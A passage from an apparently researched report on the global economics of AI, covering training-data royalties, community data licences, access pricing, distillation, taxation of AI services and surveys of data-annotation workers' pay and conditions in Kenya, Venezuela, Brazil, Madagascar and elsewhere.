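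The scheme has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had not written one and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, on 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to grant the Indian news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, which ANI accuses of training on its articles. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, an Indian exception to copyright. The judge added that models would become "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from many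 sources, and that an order would hurt Indian developers as well as ChatGPT's millions of Indian users, many of whom pay nothing. The ruling doesn't stop Parliament from passing a royalty law, but it weakens copyright owners' position in the meantime, because OpenAI has less reason to pay for a licence that a court thinks it probably doesn't need.

Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would let copyright owners refuse the use of their works as training data. Interspace Music's *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data* summarises the copyright chapter. Research institutions, museums, libraries and schools could use works for research and development. Everyone else would have to respect an owner's refusal and pay for any work whose owner had not refused, though the bill doesn't set a price.

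This would give Brazilian owners more bargaining power than the Indian scheme does, because an owner with a well-known catalogue could withhold it and negotiate. The right would be worth little to owners of ordinary web pages, and it would be hard to use without reliable ownership records.

CISAC, an international federation of authors' societies, already worried in *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* that the lower house would weaken the chapter. In June 2026 the lower house's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until there was an agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By August the committee in charge had not met for nine months, and Motta had indicated that a vote would come only after the October elections. Technology companies say the chapter would make training models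 in Brazil unviable. In *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional discusses the possibility that the lower house will delete the chapter.

Neither country has collected any royalties. Both governments want to earn money from foreign labs and build a domestic AI industry, but the same charge would apply to foreign and domestic developers. Rich countries face this conflict too. In Britain, 88 per cent of respondents to a government consultation wanted developers to need a licence in every case. But according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the government had said earlier that this would probably make the country less competitive in AI.

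### Licences for African and indigenous languages

Some communities have written their own terms instead of waiting for a law. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 310 hours of recorded speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It acts as the recordings' guardian and doesn't sell them to outside technology companies. Its licence requires projects that use the data to benefit Māori. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition, so the community gains from a service it controls.

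African researchers have tried to let local firms use data cheaply while charging foreign ones. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria drafted, gives users in developing countries easy terms and calls for users in rich countries to share the benefits, for example by paying. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), by Rajab, Aremu, Chimoto and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a small set of recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language. African firms get better terms than others, and licence income pays for more data collection.

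If a community puts its recordings online under an ordinary open licence, a large lab with thousands of chips can do far more with them than a start-up in Kampala can. A tiered licence gives the start-up the recordings without giving them to the lab for free, so the community can still earn income from the lab.

No large lab appears to have paid a significant fee under either African licence so far. Both licences are new, and the data sets are small. Labs can also use unrestricted speech and text, such as radio broadcasts, Bible translations and the volunteer recordings that Mozilla's Common Voice project gives away. If a lab did use the restricted recordings, the community would struggle to prove it, because it can't tell from the model what data was used to train it.

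Even if the labs respected every licence, the African Next Voices figures suggest that the owners of 9,000 hours of speech could charge only about $2.2 million before it became cheaper to commission new recordings. That sum would be large for a university language project but tiny for three countries with more than 300 million people in total. Communities could charge much more only if they also controlled who could make new recordings, which would mean stopping their own members from selling their voices.

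### What access to a model costs

Labs sell access to models by subscription and by usage. ChatGPT's standard paid subscription started at $20 a month in 2023, and Anthropic and Google introduced similar plans at about the same price. The table compares this price with approximate national income per person in 2024.

| Country | Income per person ($ a year) | A $20-a-month plan as a share of income |
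|---|---|---|
| United States | 84,000 | 0.3% |
| Brazil | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| India | 2,700 | 9% |
| Kenya | 2,100 | 11% |

A model costs little to serve to one more customer, so a lab can profit from charging less where people earn less, as long as richer customers can't buy at the lower price. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month, or about $4.60. This is still 2 per cent of the average Indian income, about seven times the share that an American pays for the standard plan. In November OpenAI offered a free year to Indians who signed up, and in January 2026 it began selling Go worldwide, at $8 a month in the United States.

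A lab that offers cheap or free plans may not lose income in the long run. It gains users who may pay later, can show some of them advertisements, and gets conversations in languages that are rare in its training data. An Indian user gives the lab data in partial exchange for the plan, but neither India nor the lab's home country records this as trade.

The large labs generally publish one worldwide price list, in dollars, for metered access. They can't easily discount tokens in India, because an Indian firm could resell the access to Americans. If a lab charges $10 per million tokens and a farmer's question and its answer take 2,000 tokens, the application firm pays 2 cents, whether the farmer lives in Iowa or Bihar. A subscription might cover this in Iowa, but in Bihar a few questions a day could cost more than the farmer will pay.

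Users of some languages also need more tokens to say the same thing. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found gaps of up to 15 times in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023). When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one passage in 20 languages. Its previous method of splitting text used 27 tokens for the English version and 90 for the Hindi, so the Hindi text cost more than three times as much. The new method used 24 and 31, a difference of 29 per cent. A technical change by a lab can therefore cut what an Indian firm pays to process Hindi text by more than most subsidies would.

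### Open weights and who controls them

An application firm that downloads an open-weight model pays for chips instead of a licence. Suppose a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, or $48 a day. Compared with the metered price of 2 cents a question, the firm saves money only if it answers more than 2,400 questions a day. It also needs engineers to keep the model running. The firm avoids the lab's margin, but part of the chip rent still goes to Nvidia and, in most cases, to an American cloud company.

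Foster treats openness as a relationship between companies, comparable to outsourcing. A lab that releases its weights lets other firms do the work of adapting and applying the model. Foster thinks the lab does so to compete for technological leadership, and he calls this "strategic market openness". Other firms may learn a great deal from the release, though that isn't the lab's purpose.

Critics accuse many labs of "open washing", which means calling a model open while keeping its training data secret and attaching conditions to its weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Foster agrees that such models fall short of the formal definition of open source, but argues that a partly open model can still lower a firm's costs and help it build skills. An Indian start-up that wants to retrain Llama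 on crop diseases won't reach the 700-million limit, and it doesn't need to see Meta's training data.

A lab that sells metered access to a model can raise its price, withdraw the model or block a country at any time. A lab can't take back weights that people have downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones, and then the firms that depend on them fall behind. Foster notes that private companies absorbed much of the open-source software that volunteers built, and that the big cloud and platform companies now run on it and take the profits. The same could happen with open weights, since cloud companies earn money from hosting them.

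The World Bank warns that the opportunity offered by open models may be closing. Open models made up 56 per cent of newly released notable models in 2020 and about 40 per cent in 2025. This count gives small research models the same weight as leading ones, so it doesn't show whether the best open model has fallen further behind the best closed one. Open models are still heavily used, at least on the routing service OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models handled about two thirds of the activity in July 2026. A poorer country that relies on them avoids the American labs' prices, but depends on decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou about whether the next generation will be free.

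### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $20,000 at $10 per million tokens, while the stronger model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The developer pays the same price as an ordinary user, even though the answers can help it take customers from the lab that built the stronger model.

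OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. The labs can't rely much on copyright, because American law doesn't protect text without a human author. The terms bind only people who accepted them, and a developer can collect outputs through many accounts or buy them from someone else.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.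 Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

The dispute is about rents as well as security. If distillation lets several companies offer nearly the same model, competition removes the leading lab's margin, as it did for one seller in the two-monopoly example. Countries that only buy model access are therefore likely to gain from distillation in the short run, while the United States is likely to lose. But if labs expected rivals to copy every new model, they might spend less on the next one or keep their best models to themselves.

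AI labs, like the publishers who sue them, object when others train models on their output without permission. OpenAI says it may train on articles from the open web without a licence, but it doesn't allow competitors to train on ChatGPT's answers. The legal difference is that anyone can open a web page, while ChatGPT's users must agree to a contract. Reddit also relied on contracts when it restricted access to its data and then sold licences. An archive in Nairobi or Lima that wants to earn money from its collection would probably do better to require a contract for access than to publish the collection and rely on copyright.

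### Which country may tax the payment

When a Kenyan subscribes to a chatbot, Kenya can charge value added tax, a tax on consumption, at 16 per cent. The customer pays this on top of the price, so most of the revenue comes from Kenyans rather than the lab that sells the chatbot. To get a share of the lab's earnings, Kenya has to tax the lab's income.

A government can tax a resident company on its profits from abroad. About 3,000 bilateral treaties limit how the country where those profits are earned may tax them. Under most of these treaties, that country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. An AI lab can serve every user in a country without having one. According to Regfollower, a tax news service, this gap led governments to begin work on new tax rules for services.

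Many countries levy withholding tax on payments to foreign suppliers, which means the customer holds back a percentage and hands it to its own tax office. Treaties often permit this for royalties but not for ordinary services, so the tax on an AI payment can depend on how the payment is legally classified. Payment for a licence to copy and run a model's weights looks like a royalty, while a chatbot subscription looks like payment for a service. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Indian buyers of standard foreign software were not paying royalties and did not have to withhold tax, which suggests that chatbot subscriptions would not be subject to withholding either.

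Some governments have instead adopted digital services taxes, which take a few per cent of a foreign company's revenue from local users. They presented these as something other than income taxes so that the treaties would not apply. The United States regards them as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs. India abolished the last of its levies in April 2025. Canada dropped its tax that June, two days after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya has kept a charge in a different form. Since the end of 2024 it has treated 10 per cent of a foreign digital company's Kenyan sales as profit and taxed that at 30 per cent, which comes to 3 per cent of sales.

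### The UN tax talks

Governments have been negotiating a United Nations convention on tax cooperation since 2025, along with a separate protocol on cross-border services. The United Nations plans nine sessions over three years, with final texts due by 2027. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the convention, describes the August 2026 talks in New York in its *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026).

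Under Article 5 of the draft convention, a fair division of taxing rights should reflect where markets, revenue and "users or data are located", whether or not the company has a physical presence there. Governments have rarely proposed in international negotiations that the location of data should give a country a claim to money. The article doesn't specify how much weight a country's data should have, and the latest version no longer obliges states to renegotiate treaties that conflict with it. The African Group, which speaks for 54 countries, said that without that duty the article contains no real commitment. Germany welcomed the deletion but still found the article's legal meaning unclear.

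The draft services protocol would let the customer's country tax fees for services, and it has a separate article on automated digital services. The African Group asked for AI services to be listed as an example of these. It also wanted the definition to cover services with "no or minimal" human involvement, so that an autonomous AI system would clearly fall under it. Russia supported naming AI, but the United Arab Emirates warned that the definition was already too broad.

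The main disagreement is over taxing gross payments instead of profits. Britain, France, Japan and others object that a flat percentage of revenue ignores a company's costs, so the tax can exceed the entire profit of a firm with thin margins. The African Group replies that poorer countries cannot realistically check a foreign multinational's costs, whereas a customer can easily withhold tax from a payment. European governments also want to choose which of their existing treaties the protocol would override. Ghana answered that if the core rules were optional, little of the protocol would be left. The official leading this part of the talks pointed out that negotiators can adopt a protocol by simple majority if they fail to reach consensus. Some European delegates sat out part of a session in protest.

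Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a regularly updated page, reports that a sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to last two weeks. The group, which supports the change, estimates that taxing multinationals where their real activity takes place would raise an extra $500 billion a year worldwide across all industries. A tax on AI payments alone would raise far less. If Anthropic's customers outside the United States paid it $23 billion a year, a 5 per cent tax would raise about $1.1 billion for all their governments combined, most of it in rich countries.

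### One payment under two sets of rules

Suppose a South African software firm pays an American lab $100 for metered access. The tax treaty between the two countries bars South Africa from taxing royalties, or the lab's business profits if the lab has no office there. Under a protocol like the UN draft, South Africa might withhold part of the payment as tax, assumed here to be 5 per cent. Suppose also that the lab makes $20 on the payment before tax, that the American tax rate is 21 per cent, and that the United States lets the lab subtract the South African tax from its American bill, which it might refuse to do. The last three rows show a lab that loses $3 on the payment, as Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 would imply.

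| Rules and type of lab | Customer pays ($) | South African government ($) | US government ($) | Lab's result ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, profitable lab | 100 | 0 | 4.20 | 15.80 |
| 5% withholding, profitable lab | 100 | 5 | 0 | 15.00 |
| Treaty, loss-making lab | 100 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 5% withholding, loss-making lab | 100 | 5 | 0 | −8 |
| 5% withholding, lab raises its price | 105.26 | 5.26 | 0 | −3 |

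If the lab is profitable, the American government bears $4.20 of South Africa's $5 tax through lost revenue, and the lab bears the other 80 cents. A loss-making lab has no American tax to reduce, so it bears the whole $5. If it raises its price until it again receives $100 after tax, the South African customer pays the entire tax and South Africa as a whole gains nothing. How far the lab can raise its price depends on its rivals, since a customer that can switch to an open-weight model won't accept much of an increase.

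The choice between gross and net taxation also matters for AI. If South Africa taxed profit in the example at its company rate of 27 per cent, it would collect $5.40 from the profitable lab and nothing from the other. As long as the leading labs report losses, a tax on their profits would raise no money, even if every government agreed to it.

A protocol binds only the countries that join it, and the United States left the talks in February 2025. Unless it returns, the US treaty with South Africa will still apply, and South Africa will collect nothing on the $100. Kenya has no such treaty in force, so it can already tax the payment. China is taking part in the talks, and if it joined the protocol but the United States did not, South Africa could tax South African firms' payments to Alibaba but not their payments to OpenAI.

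## Surveys and fieldwork among annotation and feedback workers

Developers usually pay for data work under contracts that neither side publishes, and trade statistics hardly show these payments. Researchers and journalists have therefore had to learn about them from the workers, and their findings depend partly on which workers they reached.

### From the developer to the worker

A developer that wants labels for a million street photographs might write the instructions, set a deadline and an acceptable error rate, and ask vendors for a price. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many AI companies, lists timeframes, payment terms and pricing among the client's decisions in its guidance for buyers. The winning vendor may employ annotators itself, post the photographs as small tasks on its own platform, or subcontract part of the job. Whoever deals with the workers sets the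 wage or the rate per photograph, checks the results, and may refuse to pay for labels that fail.

Some subcontracting chains are much longer. Tubaro and colleagues met a French worker who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American client had hired a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website, recruited through a Spanish subcontractor and left daily management to a contractor in Italy. In Madagascar, workers with a good reputation on international platforms sometimes share out their tasks among relatives and friends, which makes them small employers.

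Every company in the chain can change the price. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Left for an hour of labelling ($) |
|---|---|
| Developer agrees to pay the vendor | 10.00 |
| Vendor keeps 30 per cent | 7.00 |
| Outsourcing firm keeps 30 per cent | 4.90 |
| Checkers reject a tenth of the labels | 4.41 |
| Payment service and currency broker take 5 per cent | 4.19 |
| Worker spends a fifth of the day looking for tasks | 3.35 |

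If intermediaries keep taking the same amount, a cut in the developer's price reduces the worker's rate by a larger percentage. For example, if the developer cuts its price by 10 per cent, from $10 to $9, and the two companies still take $3 and $2.10, the worker's rate falls by about 20 per cent, from $4.90 to $3.90.

Buyers have the most control because there are few of them and many vendors. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, counts almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them, and Amazon alone uses 18. SOMO also found that a single client accounted for 48 per cent of one labelling company's profits (reported in Dias, *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, 2026).

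SOMO describes clients that push prices down, set tight deadlines and move work between vendors. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Scale AI, a large American labelling company, said that its contractors choose when and how much they work, but neither company's reply addressed prices.

A buyer can also control the work without employing the workers. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman, called Grace in the article, who trained Meta's AI systems as an employee of Sama, an American outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. Sama recorded her attendance, but she worked in Meta's software, which tracked her output and her trips to the bathroom. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings. Grace said that Meta emptied the task queues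 that night. In April Meta ended the contract and Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant.

According to Dias, Google dropped Appen in 2024 after American data workers had asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. The timing doesn't prove that Google left because of the wage demand, but other vendors' staff could easily have concluded that it did.

Workers usually can't see what the client pays, and many don't know who the client is. Dias found projects identified only by a nickname and platforms that require confidentiality agreements. Some researchers have tried to map the supply chain from outside, which can show who works for whom but not what the client pays. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes a public map by the student Cunyan Ma, which links 13 labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and 31 countries with worker sites.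 In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, workers helped map the companies that moderate content on the continent.

### What the buyer pays and what the worker receives

The clearest public comparison of what a client pays and what workers receive is still in a January 2023 article in Time magazine. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama's staff in Kenya labelled passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to train a filter. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Time calculated that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on their rank and whether they met their targets.

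Sama disputed this, saying that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Workers received 11 to 16 cents of each dollar by Time's figures, and 12 to 30 cents by Sama's. Not all of the rest was profit. If each hour of labelling also needed half an hour from an analyst on $2 an hour, the two people's combined take-home pay would be about $2.40, still less than a fifth of the $12.50.

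Buyers and vendors have rarely disclosed an hourly price since then, but there are newer figures for workers' pay. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, or $238.40, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford that scores employers. For a 45-hour week, that is about $1.22 an hour before tax. Workers on the OpenAI project had earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the texts were so disturbing. Basic pay rose by 47 per cent between the two, while Kenyan prices rose by roughly a quarter.

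In April 2026, Grace earned about 30,000 shillings a month before tax. This was no more than the minimum for a new colleague, although she had worked for Sama for more than ten years. Meta hasn't published what it paid for her time. If it paid $12.50 an hour, as OpenAI had, she received about 10 cents of each dollar.

The same hourly rate is worth less to platform workers than to Sama's office staff, because platform workers supply their own computers, electricity and workspace, which Sama has to provide for its staff. Dias describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to classify 40 posts an hour and received $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully, or just under 9 cents a post. Many said they weren't paid at all for some of the work. Some pasted the posts into ChatGPT to keep up, so some of the classifications Meta paid for came from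 a chatbot.

### Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France

*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) compares data workers in four countries, using surveys and interviews from 2018 to 2023. Tubaro and colleagues' study of Europe, Africa and Latin America draws on much of the same material and adds visits to four companies in Madagascar, interviews with managers in Egypt, and 2,428 questionnaires from Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America. Agreement between the two studies is therefore not independent confirmation.

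| Country | Questionnaires and interviews | How the researchers found people | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 and 19 | Two international platforms | Two thirds men; the main income for three quarters |
| Brazil | 477 and 15 | One international platform and online groups | Almost two thirds women; the only income for about a third |
| Madagascar | 296 and 147 | Mostly small local companies | Over two thirds men, often recent graduates |
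| France | 909 and 90 | One Paris platform open only to French residents | Mostly women; extra income for over two thirds |

Venezuelans did the lowest-paid work. Solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs, paid between 50 cents and $1.50 per thousand. Someone who solved one every ten seconds would earn between 18 and 54 cents an hour. Selfies for face-recognition data paid $3 to $5 a set, but the sellers worried about where the images would end up. Power cuts, slow connections and old computers kept many Venezuelans out of better tasks. One platform, citing poor quality, for a time limited them to 10 per cent of the tasks in each international project. They competed harder for the remaining tasks, and some wrote scripts to get round the limit.

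In Madagascar, few people can afford a home connection good enough for platform work, so companies hire staff to work in offices. Their pay is similar to that of other outsourcing workers and steadier than a platform worker's income. But about half of their pay is a performance bonus, and wages have lagged behind inflation. Some of the work is hidden from customers. French shops bought "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifters automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage.

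Brazilian data workers had family incomes about 30 per cent below the national average, and 40 per cent were unemployed, inactive or in informal work. More than one in five of the French workers lived below the poverty line. Casilli and colleagues conclude that AI companies find cheap labour wherever people have few options, including in rich countries. Their method suits that conclusion because it compares why people accept the work. It can't show how much less a Brazilian earns than a French worker for the same task, since the questionnaires came from different platforms in different years.

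### A Venezuelan family's earnings

Julian Posada, a sociologist at Yale, interviewed 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, for a book published in October 2026. He chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed unexpectedly heavy traffic from there to labelling platforms (Hendrix 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*). He had planned to travel, but the pandemic forced him to do the interviews online.

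An extract in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes one family. The father taught computer science and the mother had trained as an administrative technician. They had emigrated to Colombia, lost their income there in the pandemic and returned home. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive, a labelling platform, and marked cars and road signs on an old school computer until he had earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his own first day, and soon the whole family was working.

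The family's best day was in December 2020, when it earned $20. If four people worked eight hours each, that was about 63 cents an hour. Early in 2021 the best-paid task disappeared from Hive, and another platform, Remotasks, stopped paying by the hour. By that summer the family couldn't earn the $5 a week that Hive required before it would pay out. The parents told Posada that they were grateful for the work but could no longer live on it.

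Posada chose this family to open his book, so its income can't be treated as an average. The case is still useful evidence because the same people did the same kind of work throughout. Their skills had improved, but their pay fell by more than 90% within months because the platforms had changed the rates and the tasks.

### Pay against local alternatives

Pay that looks very low in dollars can still be more than workers could earn locally. Venezuela's legal minimum wage has been 130 bolivars a month since March 2022, worth about $30 then and less than $4 two years later, though many employers pay bonuses on top. Workers paid in dollars avoided that loss, which helps to explain why engineers were solving captchas. In Madagascar, most of the staff Casilli and colleagues studied had higher wages and better social protection than people in the informal sector.

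Sama's lowest salary is almost twice the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, which has been about 16,100 shillings since late 2024. Fairwork confirms that Sama pays above the minimum and on time, but finds that the company's living-wage formula left out food for dependants, usually a poor family's largest expense. Workers described living hand to mouth and borrowing to get through the month.

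WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports similar results from a survey with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Of the workers who replied, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. WageIndicator also calculates a "living tariff", which includes costs that the self-employed pay themselves, such as insurance, internet and power. Two in ten of the men and none of the women reached it. Most respondents had a bachelor's degree, so the minimum wage is a low benchmark for what they could have earned in a better job market.

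### Unpaid hours, lost contracts and distressing material

Hourly rates normally leave out unpaid time, such as time spent waiting for tasks. The Communications Workers of America and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and a quarter more than eight hours, but only 30 per cent received any pay for waiting. At the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce the effective hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance.

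In an earlier Fairwork survey of 752 platform workers in 94 countries, respondents spent 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid activities such as searching for jobs, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Average pay was $2.15 an hour. In the Kenyan survey, women did 20 unpaid hours a month on average, and some men reported 229 paid hours. Sama's office staff told Fairwork that they too could go unpaid for correcting rejected labels, attending meetings and catching up on targets. Sama then changed its overtime policy to include these tasks.

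Some workers are paid late or not at all. In a 2025 survey of more than 750 online workers, including freelancers outside AI, 31 per cent had experienced non-payment and 38 per cent late payment, Startups Magazine reports. Fairwork (2025) also scored 16 online work platforms. Eight scored two points or fewer out of ten, but three scored eight, so low standards are avoidable in online work.

Workers with formal employment contracts can still lack job security. As of October 2025, Sama gave no one a permanent contract, even after several years of service, and tied contract lengths to clients' projects. When Meta left, the projects ended. Conditions can also worsen quickly. Sama's Fairwork score rose from zero in 2023 to five after the company promised 24 changes, then fell to three in 2025, when Fairwork could not confirm seven of those changes.

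Some tasks harm the people who do them. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Ephantus Kanyugi of the Kenyan association had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them to train a system to write autopsy reports. He received no counselling. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that a former content moderator in Ghana told researchers he read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day. Scale AI says it warns workers about sensitive material, lets them leave a task at any time and offers mental-health support. Six in ten of the Kenyan respondents called their work mentally exhausting, though their answers also reflect long hours and fear of losing their jobs.

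Tubaro argues that relatives, local employers and informal traders make up for what workers' pay doesn't cover. A wage comparison leaves out this support, so it understates what the work costs the supplier country.

### What volunteers and exchange rates can show

Nobody has a list of all data workers from which to draw a random sample, so researchers rely on volunteers, who differ from other workers. Suppose a company pays 200 of its 1,000 workers late. If half of those 200 answer a survey but only a tenth of the others do, 100 of the 180 replies will come from people paid late. Late payment will then appear to affect 56 per cent of workers, when it affects 20 per cent.

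The direction of the bias depends on how the researchers recruit. WageIndicator reached people through a campaigning association just after Meta's withdrawal, when angry or frightened workers had good reason to reply. Surveys on Microworkers or Clickworker reach only current users, so they miss people who left because the pay was too low. Sama refused Fairwork access to its sites and permission for a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, researchers and social media, and says they are not a representative sample.

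Small samples add chance error. The Kenyan survey had 57 complete responses. If about half came from men, "two in ten" means five or six men, and the true share among similar men could be anywhere from 10% to almost 40%.

These surveys are therefore poor evidence of how common a problem is, but much better evidence that it exists and of how it comes about. A salary floor in a company's policy, a contract that ended on a known date, or two prices for the same task can't be an artifact of which workers were surveyed.

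Dias found a project that asked people to photograph and film their own identity documents and paid different amounts in different countries. The last column of the table converts the payments using approximate price levels for 2024.

| Country | Payment ($) | Roughly what it buys at American prices ($) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 25 |
| Brazil | 9 | 20 |
| Philippines | 7 | 21 |
| Mexico | 7 | 13 |
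| India | 7 | 29 |

At market exchange rates, an Indian received 28 per cent of the American payment, but that bought slightly more in India than $25 buys in the United States. In Mexico, the payment bought only about half as much. Adjusting for prices also narrows the gap between Kenya and the United States. Fifteen dollars an hour is twelve times Sama's $1.22, but only about four times as much after the adjustment.

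Purchasing power is the better measure of how a worker lives, but market exchange rates better show who captures the value, because the client saves real dollars and the supplier country can import only what the dollars it receives will buy. Neither measure fits everything a data worker buys, since rent and food are cheaper in Nairobi than in Chicago but laptops and software cost about the same. The comparison also doesn't show who kept the other $18 when an Indian worker did the job. The vendor kept it if the client paid one price for every country, but the client saved it if it set a separate price for each country.

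### From simple labels to expert feedback and training tasks

When developers mostly wanted software that recognised images, a typical task was drawing a box around a car, which almost any careful person could do. For chatbots, developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers rank several answers to the same question and the developer trains the model to give answers like those ranked highest. At first ordinary readers could do this too, but as models improved, fewer people could tell which of two answers about organic chemistry was right, and developers began to look for specialists such as chemists.

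Developers now also buy whole training tasks. An accountant might write a tax problem, assemble the documents needed to solve it, and list what a correct solution must contain. Software or another model can use the list to grade thousands of attempts by the model in training. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, gives solved mathematics and coding problems as examples of what people now produce for developers. Because a model can practise on a good task repeatedly, while a label supplies only one example, an hour of the accountant's time is worth more to the developer. However, the pay rises only because few people can do the work.

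Pay differs widely between two companies owned by Scale AI. Dawn reports that in 2025 Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and programmers who write in Spanish. Remotasks paid around one cent for some tasks that could take hours, which Kanyugi likened to "modern slavery". Scale AI said that it pays at least the minimum wage everywhere it operates. A Venezuelan living in Colombia who worked for five platforms at once earned 5 to 25 cents a task.

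Advertised hourly rates don't show how much workers earn overall. Mercor, an American company that supplies specialists to AI labs, said in October 2025 that it paid over 30,000 contractors more than $85 an hour on average, and more than $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about $50 a day per contractor, or 35 minutes' work. Some contractors were probably inactive on a given day, and others may have worked full time, but most can't have been living on this work.

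Specialists face some of the same insecurity as labellers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who signed up to train language models when he was about to start a doctorate in literature. Outlier suspended him and left him unpaid. Posada told Hendrix that similar terms were reaching doctors and lawyers. In the American survey, 36 per cent of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

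The shift has changed which countries receive the money. Dawn reports that the work is spreading in the United States and Europe, where pay is much higher. Workers in poorer countries still do routine tasks, but platforms can leave quickly. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in March 2024 that Remotasks had cut off its workers in Kenya. By June 2026 WageIndicator was again listing the platform as active there.

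In the earlier example of a $100 payment for access to a model, the lab spent $2 on data work, and half of that went to workers in supplier countries. If specialists in rich countries now received 70 per cent of the workers' half, supplier countries would get 30 cents instead of $1. A larger budget for feedback could offset this, and so could hiring specialists in poorer countries. A Malaysian biologist or a Mexican programmer can do the jobs that Outlier advertised, and Americans can't easily compete with them on local languages. Countries with many graduates and a language that developers need should therefore do better than countries that offered mainly low wages.

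Palazzolo writes that developers have also cut their spending on data vendors from time to time, and that Appen has responded by selling more to Chinese model builders. The Egyptian companies that Tubaro and colleagues visited already worked for clients in China and the Gulf. A second group of buyers gives a vendor some protection when one client leaves.

### The International Labour Organization and its new treaty

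The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has surveyed platform workers since 2015 (Rani, *If AI Had An Off Switch, Would You Use it?*). Casilli and colleagues cite its 2021 figures for average hourly earnings, which were $3.30 for data workers and $7.60 for online freelancers such as designers and programmers. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024) describes data workers' place in the value chain as a loop, because they prepare the data before a model is trained and check its output afterwards.

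The agency has also studied workers outside platforms. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams draw on surveys of annotators and content moderators at outsourcing companies in India and Kenya. They found that even workers with advanced degrees were not paid fairly, and they blame unequal power and a lack of transparency in how the companies organise the work.

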